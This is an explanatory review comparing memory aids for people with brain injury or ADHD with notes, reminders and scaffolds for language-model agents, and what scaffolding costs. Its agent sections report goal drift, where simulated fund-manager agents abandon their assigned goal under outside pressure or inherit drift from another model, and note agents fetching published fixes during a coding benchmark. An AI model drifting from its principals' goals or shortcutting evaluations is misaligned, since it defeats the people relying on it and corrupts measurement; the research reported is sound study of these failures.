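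A text like this works only if the reader already remembers an intention to review, so Fish and colleagues taught the call times with errorless learning, which prevents wrong guesses during training. The woman with the passport would pause, look for an intention and find none. She would need a text that said "open notebook". A cue with no content is also useful for diagnosis, as Manly and colleagues point out. If a meaningless tone is enough to restore someone's performance, they must have understood and remembered the task.

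The same approach has had some success with teenagers. *Rehabilitation of Prospective Memory in Paediatric Acquired Brain Injury* (Rous, 2011), a doctoral thesis, tested "STOP" texts on seven people aged 12 to 17 who had to make three calls a day. The texts made a significant difference for four of them.

### From phone calls to people's own goals

The training in these text-message experiments comes from Goal Management Training, a course based on Duncan's theory of goal neglect. People usually take it in groups, over eight or more sessions. They practise setting goals, breaking them into steps, noticing slips and checking what they are doing against what they intended. Levine, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned people with traumatic brain injuries to a brief version of the course or to training in motor skills, and only those who took the course improved significantly on paper-and-pencil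 versions of everyday tasks.

Paper tasks in a clinic are a fairly easy test because someone else sets the task and says when to begin. At home, people have to notice when to use the method, which poor executive function makes difficult. Regular prompts might make up for this.

Gracey, Fish and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized controlled trial of assisted intention monitoring*, combined goal management training with text prompts and tested the combination on people's own goals. They randomised 74 people with brain injuries and executive problems. One group had two sessions of the training, then eight "STOP" texts every working day for three weeks. The other group learned about brain injury, played Tetris and received eight texts a day asking them to ignore the message. The second group then got the training and "STOP" texts, while the first got neither.

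The benefit was small. Among people who completed the trial, those receiving the training and texts achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their daily intentions, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 7.4. That analysis leaves out the 15 people who dropped out and draws partly on the second phase, when the comparison group received no texts or sessions. The stricter analysis, which counted everyone in their randomly assigned group and compared the groups after the first phase, found no significant difference.

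Apart from a phone task like the earlier one, Gracey and colleagues also had to rely largely on diaries in which people recorded their own successes. Their trial excluded people whose memory was too poor to retain the training or their intentions, which makes sense for this method but limits who can use it. Everyone who got the texts also got the training, so the trial can't show which helped, if either did. Other evidence on the prompts is mixed. In a brain-imaging study that Gracey and colleagues cite, periodic alerts did not improve performance on a test of sustained attention, but they reduced activity in a region involved in control.

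### A checklist and a pager for the same person

R.P. had a brain haemorrhage at 42 that damaged both frontal lobes. Nearly two decades later, her intelligence and memory were average. She knew what she needed to do each day and wanted to do it, but she took an estimated five hours to get ready in the morning and 90 minutes to get ready for bed, and she often missed her medication. On the Hotel test, she attempted only two of the five jobs, even though she could state the aim and the tester reminded her of it halfway through.

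Fish, Manly and Wilson (2007), in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits*, compared two aids for these problems. One was a checklist of the stages of her routine, with a box to tick after each. The other was NeuroPage, the paging service, which sent 14 short messages a day, such as "bath time". She used the checklist for two separate fortnights, then the pager for 17 days, with periods without either in between. Finally, she used both together for a fortnight.

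| Measure | Checklist, compared with no aid | Pager, compared with no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ready in the morning | No significant change | 61 minutes faster |
| Getting ready for bed | 13 minutes faster | 37 minutes faster |
| Medication | More doses without a prompt from her husband | Every dose without a prompt from her husband |

R.P. filled in the checklist diligently, so she wasn't neglecting it. Fish and colleagues suggest that she looked at it during pauses, whereas the pager could interrupt whatever she was absorbed in. They also think the messages may have felt as though they came from another person. Her husband called the pager a "friendly helper". They acknowledge that both explanations are guesses. When she no longer had the pager, she immediately returned to her old timings.

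This evidence comes from one patient, whose husband kept the records and knew which aid she was using, though he is very unlikely to have imagined an hour's difference every morning. The checklist's poor results may also depend on the task. Ten years earlier, R.P. spent up to 90 minutes in the bath, washing 33 parts of her body in sequence and starting again whenever she lost her place. A checklist that cut the sequence to eight parts, used with the pager, reduced this to 30 minutes. Ticking off steps may help someone who loses her place in a fixed sequence more than someone who drifts away from it.

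Her history also shows how people stop using aids. She kept her first pager for about five years, then exchanged it for an electronic organiser she could program herself, hoping for more independence. She could program it but used it less and less and finally stopped. Six months after the later study, she was still using the new pager but had given up the checklist. There seem to be no good figures on how often people with executive problems abandon checklists. R.P. complied excellently for six weeks in all, but researchers were waiting for the results, so her compliance is little guide to what happens over a year.

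### Calendars and task lists in ADHD

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often describe something like goal neglect. They know about the deadline and mean to start, but then do something else. The evidence that this is the same failure is fairly indirect. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* used Duncan's letter task with people from the general population, whose symptoms were too mild for a diagnosis. *Inattention and task switching performance* reports that the letter task was the only task related to working memory that was independently linked to inattention.

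Two trials published in 2010 are the best-known evidence that organisational training helps adults with ADHD. Safren and colleagues randomised 86 adults who still had symptoms despite taking medication. One group had 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy that taught them to keep a calendar and a task list, manage distractions and question unhelpful thoughts. The other group learned relaxation and received information and support. On a standard symptom scale, 67% of the first group improved substantially, compared with 33% of the second. Solanto and colleagues randomised 88 adults to 12 weeks of group training in time management, organisation and planning, or to a support group. The training reduced inattention more than the support group did.

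Both trials are stronger than trials with a waiting list because they compared the training with another treatment and used interviewers who didn't know which treatment people had received. Still, the interviewers relied on reports from participants, who knew what they had been taught. The calendar was part of a package in both trials, so neither can isolate its effect. Safren and colleagues found that people who had responded to treatment kept their gains for a year, but symptom scores don't measure whether they were still using their task lists. In 2018, Cochrane reviewers examined 14 trials of cognitive behavioural treatments with 700 adults and judged the evidence of short-term benefit to be of low quality.

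### If-then plans

A plan can also tie the goal to a situation in advance, in the form "if this happens, then I will do that". Psychologists call this an *implementation intention*. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* gives the example of planning to take medication when brushing one's teeth in the morning. Brushing then serves as the prompt, so the person needn't carry a device or decide anything at the time.

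Gawrilow and Gollwitzer (2008) tested if-then plans on children with ADHD, using a computer task in which the children had to press a key for some pictures and hold back for others. Those who had only the goal of holding back did worse than children without ADHD. Those who had an if-then plan for the pictures where they had to hold back did as well as children without ADHD. In a second experiment, children did best when they had both the plan and stimulant medication.

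Holding back from pressing a key for a few minutes is very different from finishing homework. The picture appears on a screen in front of the child, whereas in daily life the "if" may be easy to miss, or may never happen. There is less evidence from everyday life, and some of it concerns brain injury instead. Headway, a British charity for people with brain injuries, summarises a pilot trial by Hart and Vaccaro (2017) that sent if-then plans by text to people with moderate or severe injuries. The plans improved community activity and social relations but not scores on a measure of goal attainment. The trial had only eight participants, so both results are weak evidence.

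### Whether help must be there when the action is due

The psychologist Russell Barkley argues that advice often fails people with ADHD because they have trouble doing what they know, rather than knowing what to do. On this view, teaching skills in a clinic should achieve little by itself, and help has to be present at the "point of performance", his term for the place and time where the action is due. A child who forgets to hand in homework, for example, would need a reminder at the classroom door more than a lesson on being organised.

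Abikoff and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 158 children with ADHD to training in organisational skills, to a waiting list, or to a programme in which parents and teachers rewarded them for being organised without teaching them how. Both treatments worked much better than waiting, and the skills training did better than the rewards only on parents' ratings of organisation. Many of the children presumably already knew how to do things like pack a school bag, which may be why rewards helped without teaching. However, the parents and teachers who rated the children had also taken part in the treatments, so their hopes may have biased their ratings.

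The results for adults in the trials and for if-then plans fit Barkley's claim but don't really test it. The adults went to a clinic and improved elsewhere, which may seem to count against him, but at the clinic they learned to carry a calendar and a list, which are at hand when the action is due. An if-then plan is similar, because people make it beforehand and the situation triggers it later.

The experiments on brain injury test more directly whether an aid has to be present at the moment of action, though in a different group of people. The "STOP!" texts in the voicemail study never came within an hour of a call and still helped, so a prompt doesn't always have to arrive at that moment. R.P.'s checklist and the sheets of paper in Duncan's task were there at the right moment but helped much less than an interruption or a question, so an aid can apparently be present without getting someone's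 attention.

Timing and content probably matter a good deal for everyday goals. The largest pager trial found gains of about 25 percentage points from messages that named the task and arrived when it was due, while Gracey and colleagues found gains of less than four from randomly timed messages that named no task. The two trials recruited different people and counted different tasks, so the gap could have other causes. A fairer test would send people with ADHD the same reminder at different times, chosen at random, and record objectively whether they did the task.

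## Whether notes and reminders keep language-model agents on task

Like the people in Duncan's experiments, language-model agents can break a rule they could still repeat, and the problem may get worse over the course of a long task. Researchers use the term *goal drift* for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over a long run.

Notes and reminders should work well if agents drift because they have lost the goal, but repeating the goal may not be enough if it is still in the context and something else there has more influence.

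### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in an agent that managed a simulated investment firm's portfolio one quarter at a time. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the agent's context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, for example by describing the success of rival funds or passing on complaints from investors. None contained an instruction to change its goal.

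Every stock served one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that it invested in stocks serving the assigned goal. The drift score compares this share in a run without pressure with the share in a run with it:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

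Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. All four drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. The two more capable models drifted most with the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

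A firmer prompt helped less when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, the agent first pursued profit for a temporary phase and was supposed to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after temporary phases of 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it didn't always sell everything it should have. The other models were also worse at selling stocks they shouldn't hold than at not buying them.

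At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini gave a wrong or mixed answer in a large majority of runs, so its failure was not quite goal neglect, in which the goal is remembered but not acted on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a wrong answer.

### Distance from the goal or a bad example

A long temporary phase could cause drift because it puts a lot of text between the instructions and the decision. It also fills the context with examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so the agent may keep pursuing that goal.

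To separate these explanations, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless piece of text, repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance alone explained little of it. They then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced its replies with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would produce more nonsense and fail to buy anything. Agents drifted more when the context contained more of these replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to do worst here too.

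Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If the result holds, it matters for the design of notes, because a scaffold that preserves everything an agent has done also preserves its bad examples, which may influence the agent more than one line stating the goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They ran each experiment ten times with a firmly worded prompt. Under the same kind of pressure as in the original experiments, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations, but the older GPT-4o mini still did.

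The newer models did worse when they took over another model's run. Menon and colleagues gave each of them the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and let it continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting and generally made things worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

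In a harder test, models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and then for ten more after it should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. This looks much more like goal neglect than forgetting.

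Some of this may have come from confusion about the instructions. The prompt in these experiments specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. When Menon and colleagues removed that line from the test with the 30-quarter history, GPT-5-mini no longer followed the goal perfectly, though most other models changed little. The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite messages urging them to go by medical need. When agents took over a drifting run, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task is the main reason, but one goal may also have been more acceptable to the models than the other. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

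An agent that takes over a project can therefore inherit its mistakes. The website agent would usually receive a progress file rather than a complete history, so it should have fewer bad examples to copy. But a short file is more likely to omit evidence that an earlier session went wrong.

Most models in the trading experiments also drifted more after temporary phases of 32 quarters than after 16. Real projects can be much longer. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically. A history of that length is far too big for a context window, but a full window may not be the cause of the failures. Agents in the trading simulation drifted at a small fraction of that length,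 and filler text of the same length had much less effect.

### A second model that gives reminders

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a broader problem they call *behavioural state decay*, in which information that should shape an agent's next action stops doing so, even though it may still be in the context window. This information can include the goal, facts about the task, unfinished steps and failed attempts. For example, an agent might see a command fail and later try almost the same command again.

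Their remedy, developed at Meta, is a second model that watches the first and can interrupt it. The first model, the *action agent*, works as usual. The second, the *memory agent*, goes through the same routine before each of the action agent's steps:

1. It receives the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes, called the *memory bank*.
2. It edits the bank by saving, updating or deleting entries. One part of the bank holds fairly stable facts, such as requirements and file locations. Another records what the action agent has tried and what happened. A third is a private summary of progress and open problems, which the action agent never sees.
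3. It reads the updated bank alongside the recent messages, and either writes a short reminder or chooses to stay silent.
4. The scaffold adds any reminder to the action agent's next call. The reminder isn't a permanent part of the context.

Wu and colleagues write the second and third steps as two decisions:

$$B_t \sim \pi_M^{\text{edit}}(\cdot \mid x, w_t, B_{t-1}), \qquad i_t \sim \pi_M^{\text{intervene}}(\cdot \mid x, w_t, B_t)$$

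Here $x$ is the task, $w_t$ the recent messages, $B_t$ the bank and $i_t$ either a reminder or nothing. Because the decisions are separate, the memory agent can record a fact now and hold it back until it matters.

In one test, a customer asked an airline's agent for compensation and claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed him as a regular member. Without the memory agent, the action agent believed him and paid. With it, a reminder to rely on verified records arrived in time. The action agent had already seen the record in both runs, so it didn't need new information.

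Wu and colleagues tried the method on two sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line jobs, such as repairing code. τ²-Bench consists of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6, and the action agent was either Opus 4.6 or the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Tasks | Action agent | Passed alone | Passed with reminders | Extra tasks passed |
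|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

All four results improved with reminders, but the samples are small, and an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the runs with and without reminders were independent, the standard error of the difference for Sonnet 4.5 on Terminal-Bench would be about 7.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 8.3-point gain. On τ²-Bench it would be about 4 points, compared with a gain of 6.8. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both runs used the same tasks, but the gains for Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

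### How much the stored notes contributed

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, testing on τ²-Bench with Sonnet 4.5 as the action agent and Opus 4.6 as the memory agent.

| Version | Share passed | Tasks passed out of 278 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 55.0% | 153 |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step, no reminders | 58.6% | 163 |
| Reminders, but no memory bank | 60.8% | 169 |
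| Mem0, an existing memory system that retrieves stored notes | 60.8% | 169 |
| Full system | 61.2% | 170 |
| Memory bank and a reminder at every step | 61.5% | 171 |

The full system passed only one more task than the version with no memory bank. That gap is smaller than the difference between the full system's score in this comparison and its score in Wu and colleagues' main results (61.8%, or 172 tasks). On this measure, neither the stored notes nor the option to stay silent made a detectable difference.

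Wu and colleagues give more emphasis to another average, which counts the airline, the shop and the telecoms company equally. On that average, the full system scores 64.3% and reminders without a bank score 61.0%. But this gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 114 telecoms tasks. The full system passed 39 airline tasks, against 31 for the version without a bank, but only 66 telecoms tasks, against 76. Stored notes may well help with airline rules, which an agent often has to apply many turns after learning a relevant fact. With one conversation per task, though, the evidence for this is weak, and the telecoms result is about equally good evidence that the notes hindered the agent.

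Without its bank, the memory agent is a second model that reads the recent conversation and comments on it. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a stronger model checking a weaker one's work. Opus 4.6 passed 66.2% of the τ²-Bench tasks by itself, so it could often solve tasks that Sonnet 4.5 couldn't. If the Terminal-Bench results hold up, this can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 with reminders passed two more tasks there than Opus 4.6 did alone. The fairest test in these results is the one in which Opus 4.6 reminded another copy of itself, because the two copies were equally capable. The gains were then only two tasks out of 85 and seven out of 278.

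A weaker memory agent lowered performance until it was trained for the role. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, watch a larger model from the same family on another set of command-line tasks. Before training, it lowered the larger model's average score from 0.709 to 0.693. They then trained it, first on examples of a prompted memory agent's work and then on whether its own reminders led to success, and the score rose to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, the trained version helped the larger model pass three more of the 85 tasks.

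How much a reminder helps therefore depends on the judgement behind it. Even Opus 4.6 sometimes presented a guess with too much confidence, repeated what the action agent already knew, or raised a doubt that led to needless checks. The results are stronger evidence for having a commentator judge what matters now than for keeping a separate store of notes. Stores could still be useful in other settings, because these tasks were single conversations whose recent messages may have contained most of what the agent needed. The website agent, for example, starts its second session with no messages, so a commentator without notes would have nothing to work from.

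### Who decides when to consult the notes

Most scaffolds with a memory tool leave notes unread until the agent decides to search them. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) tested two ways to make that decision easier.

One of them, Hooks, attaches a condition to each note. The note "run unit tests before deploying this project" might come with a short piece of code that detects when the agent is about to deploy. The scaffold then inserts the note without waiting for a request. The other, Foresight, uses a separate model to predict what information the agent will request and fetches it in advance. The agent still has to request the information, but it gets it sooner.

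Zhuang and colleagues compared these methods with six existing memory systems on 173 tasks in simulated personal apps, such as finding a client's office and then posting a meeting notice. Hooks reached 41.2% of the checkpoints and Foresight 44.3%, compared with 36.5% for the best existing system. GPT-5.4-mini did the tasks, and Qwen3-8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters, managed the memory. The advantage is therefore unlikely to have come from a more capable model's advice, as it may have in Wu and colleagues' experiments. But the systems also organised their notes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what triggered a check of the notes.

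In another experiment, Zhuang and colleagues took two of the existing systems and added a search at the points where the agent needed personal information. Mem0's score rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, and the best existing system's score rose from 36.5% to 39.1%. The notes were the same kind as before, so the agents had presumably been failing to check them when they needed to. The extra searches nearly doubled the time the tasks took, and both systems still scored below Hooks.

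However, Foresight, which leaves the agent to request notes, scored higher than Hooks, which delivers them automatically. An agent in the middle of a task may recognise that a note would be useful in a situation that conditions written in advance don't cover.

Robots provide a more controlled comparison. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a memory for a simulated robot arm that has to use information it can no longer see, such as which container covers a cube or how many times it has swung an object. At the start of a task, a model works out from the instructions what to track, and other software keeps those records up to date, so the memory doesn't store everything in view. The scaffold retrieves a record only if the robot's next step depends on the past.

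With this system, the robot succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 33% for a similar robot without memory. When Zhang and colleagues instead let a vision-language model decide at every step whether to consult the records, success fell by 11.9 percentage points. The drop was 17.2 points on tasks where the records contained useful information and 3.0 points on the rest. The model sometimes retrieved irrelevant history and changed a step that the robot should have based on what it could currently see. The robot's planner was a small model with about four billion parameters, and a stronger one might choose better.

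Zhang and colleagues also removed individual kinds of record. Without its record of the route, the robot's success fell by 68 points on two tasks in which it had to repeat a path. On other tasks, the software recorded routes but never retrieved them, and removing those records changed success by less than a point. The accuracy of the records also mattered. In a task that required a set number of swings, the robot succeeded in 82 of 88 attempts when its count was exact and in none of 17 when the count was too low.

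These results partly match those from pagers and notebooks. In both cases, information helps more when it arrives at the right moment than when the user has to remember to look for it. But the people who programmed the pagers knew what was due and when, while a scaffold's reminders often rely on guesses about both.

### Taking the notes away from recent models

Stored notes made little difference in the τ²-Bench conversations, but they made a large difference to much stronger models on a longer task. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, had agents play Minecraft, a game where players explore a large world, gather materials and build things. One task was to mine a diamond, starting from nothing. The other was to defeat the Ender Dragon, a powerful enemy that takes a great deal of preparation, and it lasted up to 36,000 steps.

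The agent's memory is a folder of files. The scaffold saves pictures and a record of every action, and keeps a searchable index of when and where things happened. The agent writes its own files on the world, its current plan and procedures that have worked, and it periodically reviews its experience to update them, which Su and colleagues call *consolidation*. It decides for itself when to search. These are the average numbers of milestones that two of OpenAI's 2026 models reached over three runs:

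| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol, diamond (of 10) | GPT-5.6 Sol, dragon (of 24) | GPT-6 Astra, diamond (of 10) | GPT-6 Astra, dragon (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Full memory | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Without saved pictures | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Plain log in place of the index | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

GPT-6 Astra reached nearly ten more milestones on the dragon task with the full memory than without any. Removing the pictures, the index or consolidation individually took away about two-thirds of that gain, and without consolidation it reached 9.0 milestones. The three losses add up to about 20 milestones, twice what the whole memory contributed, so the parts must depend on one another. For instance, an index is useful mainly because it leads to the pictures, and an agent can hardly find an old picture without one. The loss from removing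 one part therefore doesn't measure that part's share of the gain.

Three runs per version is very few, though these differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Minecraft also suits this kind of memory, because so much depends on returning to places the agent has visited. The game included no attempts to persuade the agent to adopt another goal, so the experiment tested whether notes help an agent continue a task but didn't test whether they protect it from drift.

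The content of the notes mattered more than their number. Su and colleagues gave new agents none, part or all of the memory from an earlier exploration of the same world and asked them to find iron, diamond or gold. Agents given none of it succeeded in one of 12 attempts, and agents given all of it succeeded in 11 of 12. Agents given only memory from before the earlier explorer found the ore did no better than those given none.

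One agent in these experiments also corrected a mistake it had inherited. Its character had died in lava in an earlier life in the game. The detailed records let the agent trace the death to a procedure it had written, which stopped the character from moving cautiously, and it disabled that procedure. Menon and colleagues' agents often failed to make this kind of correction when they took over a drifting portfolio. But a death in lava is much clearer evidence of a mistake than a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, and a single success can't show how often agents catch such errors.

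Agents can also do worse with notes than without them. In *HyMem*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4 on two sets of research questions. The model answered 56.6% of each set correctly when a simple loop kept its whole history in one context. When a scaffold replaced the history with running summaries, the scores fell to 51.2% and 42.0%. With A-MEM, a system of linked notes, they fell to 49.6% and 36.7%. The researchers' own scaffold, which keeps the agent's plans separate from the raw output of its tools, scored 66.7% and 61.3%. They argue that summaries often drop essential steps of reasoning, and that searching old notes can lose the order of events. An agent may therefore do better with its full history than with poor notes, as long as the history fits in the context window.

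## What scaffolding costs and who supplies the work

Notes and reminders often raise success rates, but that doesn't make them cheap. The woman renewing her passport spends very little on a notebook and phone alarms. If she also needs a therapist to teach her to use the notebook and a daughter to plan each errand, most of the cost is other people's time. Aids have four kinds of cost, for people and for agents:

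| Cost | For a person | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the aid | Fees for a paging service, time spent setting reminders | Text that the scaffold adds to every call, calls to a second model |
| Designing and maintaining it | Training with a notebook, changes when routines change | Engineers' work on instructions, tools and new releases |
| Judgement borrowed from whoever writes the reminders | A relative who divides an errand into steps | A stronger model that decides what the agent should attend to |
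| Harm from wrong or stale entries | An alarm for a dose that the doctor has since changed | A feature still marked "passing" after a later change broke it |

Running costs are the easiest to measure for agents, because companies charge for most models by the token.

### Cost per success

A scaffold can make each run more expensive and still save money if it prevents enough failed runs. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) adapts a measure from production economics to this trade-off. If runs are independent, cost $c$ on average and succeed with probability $p$, one success takes $1/p$ runs on average, so its expected cost is $c/p$.

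Wu and colleagues' command-line tasks provide an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 37.6% of them alone and 45.9% with reminders from a second model. If a plain run costs $c_0$ and a run with reminders costs $c_1$, reminders lower the cost per success only if

$$\frac{c_1}{0.459} < \frac{c_0}{0.376}, \quad \text{that is, } c_1 < 1.22\,c_0$$

Suppose a plain run costs $1, so that a success costs $2.66 on average. If reminders raise the cost of a run to $1.10, a success costs $2.40. If they raise it to $1.50, a success costs $3.27, and running the plain agent more often would be cheaper.

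The permitted cost increase is smaller when the gain is smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 43.5% to 45.9% with reminders, so its runs could cost only about 5% more. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory agent adds cost, and this is one reason they tried training an openly available model for the role. Consulting a strong model before every step could easily add more than 22% to the cost, although its reminders may also shorten runs by preventing repeated mistakes.

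### When retries can't replace a scaffold

An agent with a pass rate of 37.6% over 85 tasks might pass 32 of them every time and the other 53 never, rather than having a 37.6% chance on each. For those 53, $p$ is zero and the cost per success is infinite, so retries can't replace a scaffold that makes success possible. The website agent is in this position if it starts its second session with an empty folder. A scaffold that costs over 20 times as much as a plain run, as one of Anthropic's did, can still be worth having if the plain run never produces a working application.

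Real agents seem to be closer to this extreme than their averages suggest. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 versions of a programming agent's scaffold, running each version twice on the same 50 tasks. The agent solved 30.5% of tasks on average, and the two runs had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. If every task had the same 30.5% chance of being solved, the runs would have agreed only about 58% of the time. These figures imply that a second attempt at a failed task succeeded only about 9% of the time.

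Anyone who retries until the agent succeeds also has to be able to tell when it has succeeded. Depending on the version, Ben Sghaier and colleagues' agent proposed a change to the code in 52% to 94% of tasks, but only 23% to 39% of tasks ended with a correct one. The researchers used tests to identify the correct changes, whereas a user may have to check by hand. If each check costs $k$, the cost per success rises to $(c+k)/p$, which makes a high success rate more valuable. In the example with Sonnet 4.5, if checking costs as much as a plain run, a run with reminders can cost up to 1.44 times as much as a plain one without raising the cost per success.

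### What a more elaborate scaffold buys

An agent may pass different tasks when it is rerun, which makes comparisons between scaffolds hard to interpret. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the differences between scaffolds with the differences between repeated runs. They tested seven models in three scaffolds on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool for typing commands and never shortens the history. The others, Claude Code and OpenCode, add tools for searching and editing files, long instructions and automatic shortening of old history. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted a larger set of 447. Liu and Han cut off internet access because the agent had fetched the published fix in 71% of early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen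 models.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the hard tasks, the scaffolds' averages over the seven models differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold again. Switching models changed 26%.

Some combinations of model and scaffold did make a difference. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode's pass rate was 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds', probably in part because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Testing the scaffolds with only one of these models would therefore lead an engineer to the wrong conclusion about the other.

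With some models, costs varied much more between scaffolds than success rates did. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per run than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Over two rounds of the hard tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36. Each solved task therefore cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. The five extra successes may well be due to chance. Even if Claude Code did cause them, each would have cost about 25 yuan in extra spending, far more than its average cost per success.

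Part of the difference comes from the text a scaffold sends with every call. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But a scaffold with short instructions can still use more tokens overall if it takes more steps, because every step resends the growing history. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent, the simplest scaffold, took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens.

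These results measure the value of extra scaffolding. They don't show that a model could do without a scaffold, because even mini-SWE-agent is one. Most of these bug fixes also fit within a single context window, so they are a poor test of how much a scaffold's notes help.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming scaffold, using the same model throughout and tasks again drawn from SWE-bench Verified. The engineers' continuing work on the scaffold produced no significant upward trend in the success rate, which peaked at 39% in one of the earliest releases.

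Token use per task rose 71%, from an average of about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. If cost increases in proportion, the success rate would have had to rise from 30.5% to about 52% to keep the cost per success the same. The opening instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sent those instructions again along with the whole conversation.

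One release used 52% more tokens than the version released a day earlier, but its success rate was still 26%. Its engineers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents search output to the model. The changes passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code ran properly but not how the agent behaved. Many programming agents update themselves, so a user's costs can jump overnight, and the user may blame the model.

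This pace of change takes a lot of work. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days and about 20 code changes per day. Bug fixes made up roughly 30% of the changes across the five scaffolds that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed.

The work may still have been useful. Some of it had other purposes, such as translating the interface, that a bug-fixing test doesn't measure. Engineers may also have tuned later releases for newer models than the one in the experiment. With only 100 runs per release, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Basic engineering can matter far more than later refinements. Liu and Han cite a programming benchmark on which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

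### Pagers, training and unpaid time

After the NeuroPage trials, a British local health authority set up a nationwide commercial paging service. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2003) describe its first 40 clients, who were aged 14 to 81. Most were men, and traumatic brain injury was the most common diagnosis. More than a quarter of the messages concerned medication. From 2007, clients could get the messages on their own mobile phones instead of a separate device. Someone still had to enter the messages and update them when a client's routine changed.

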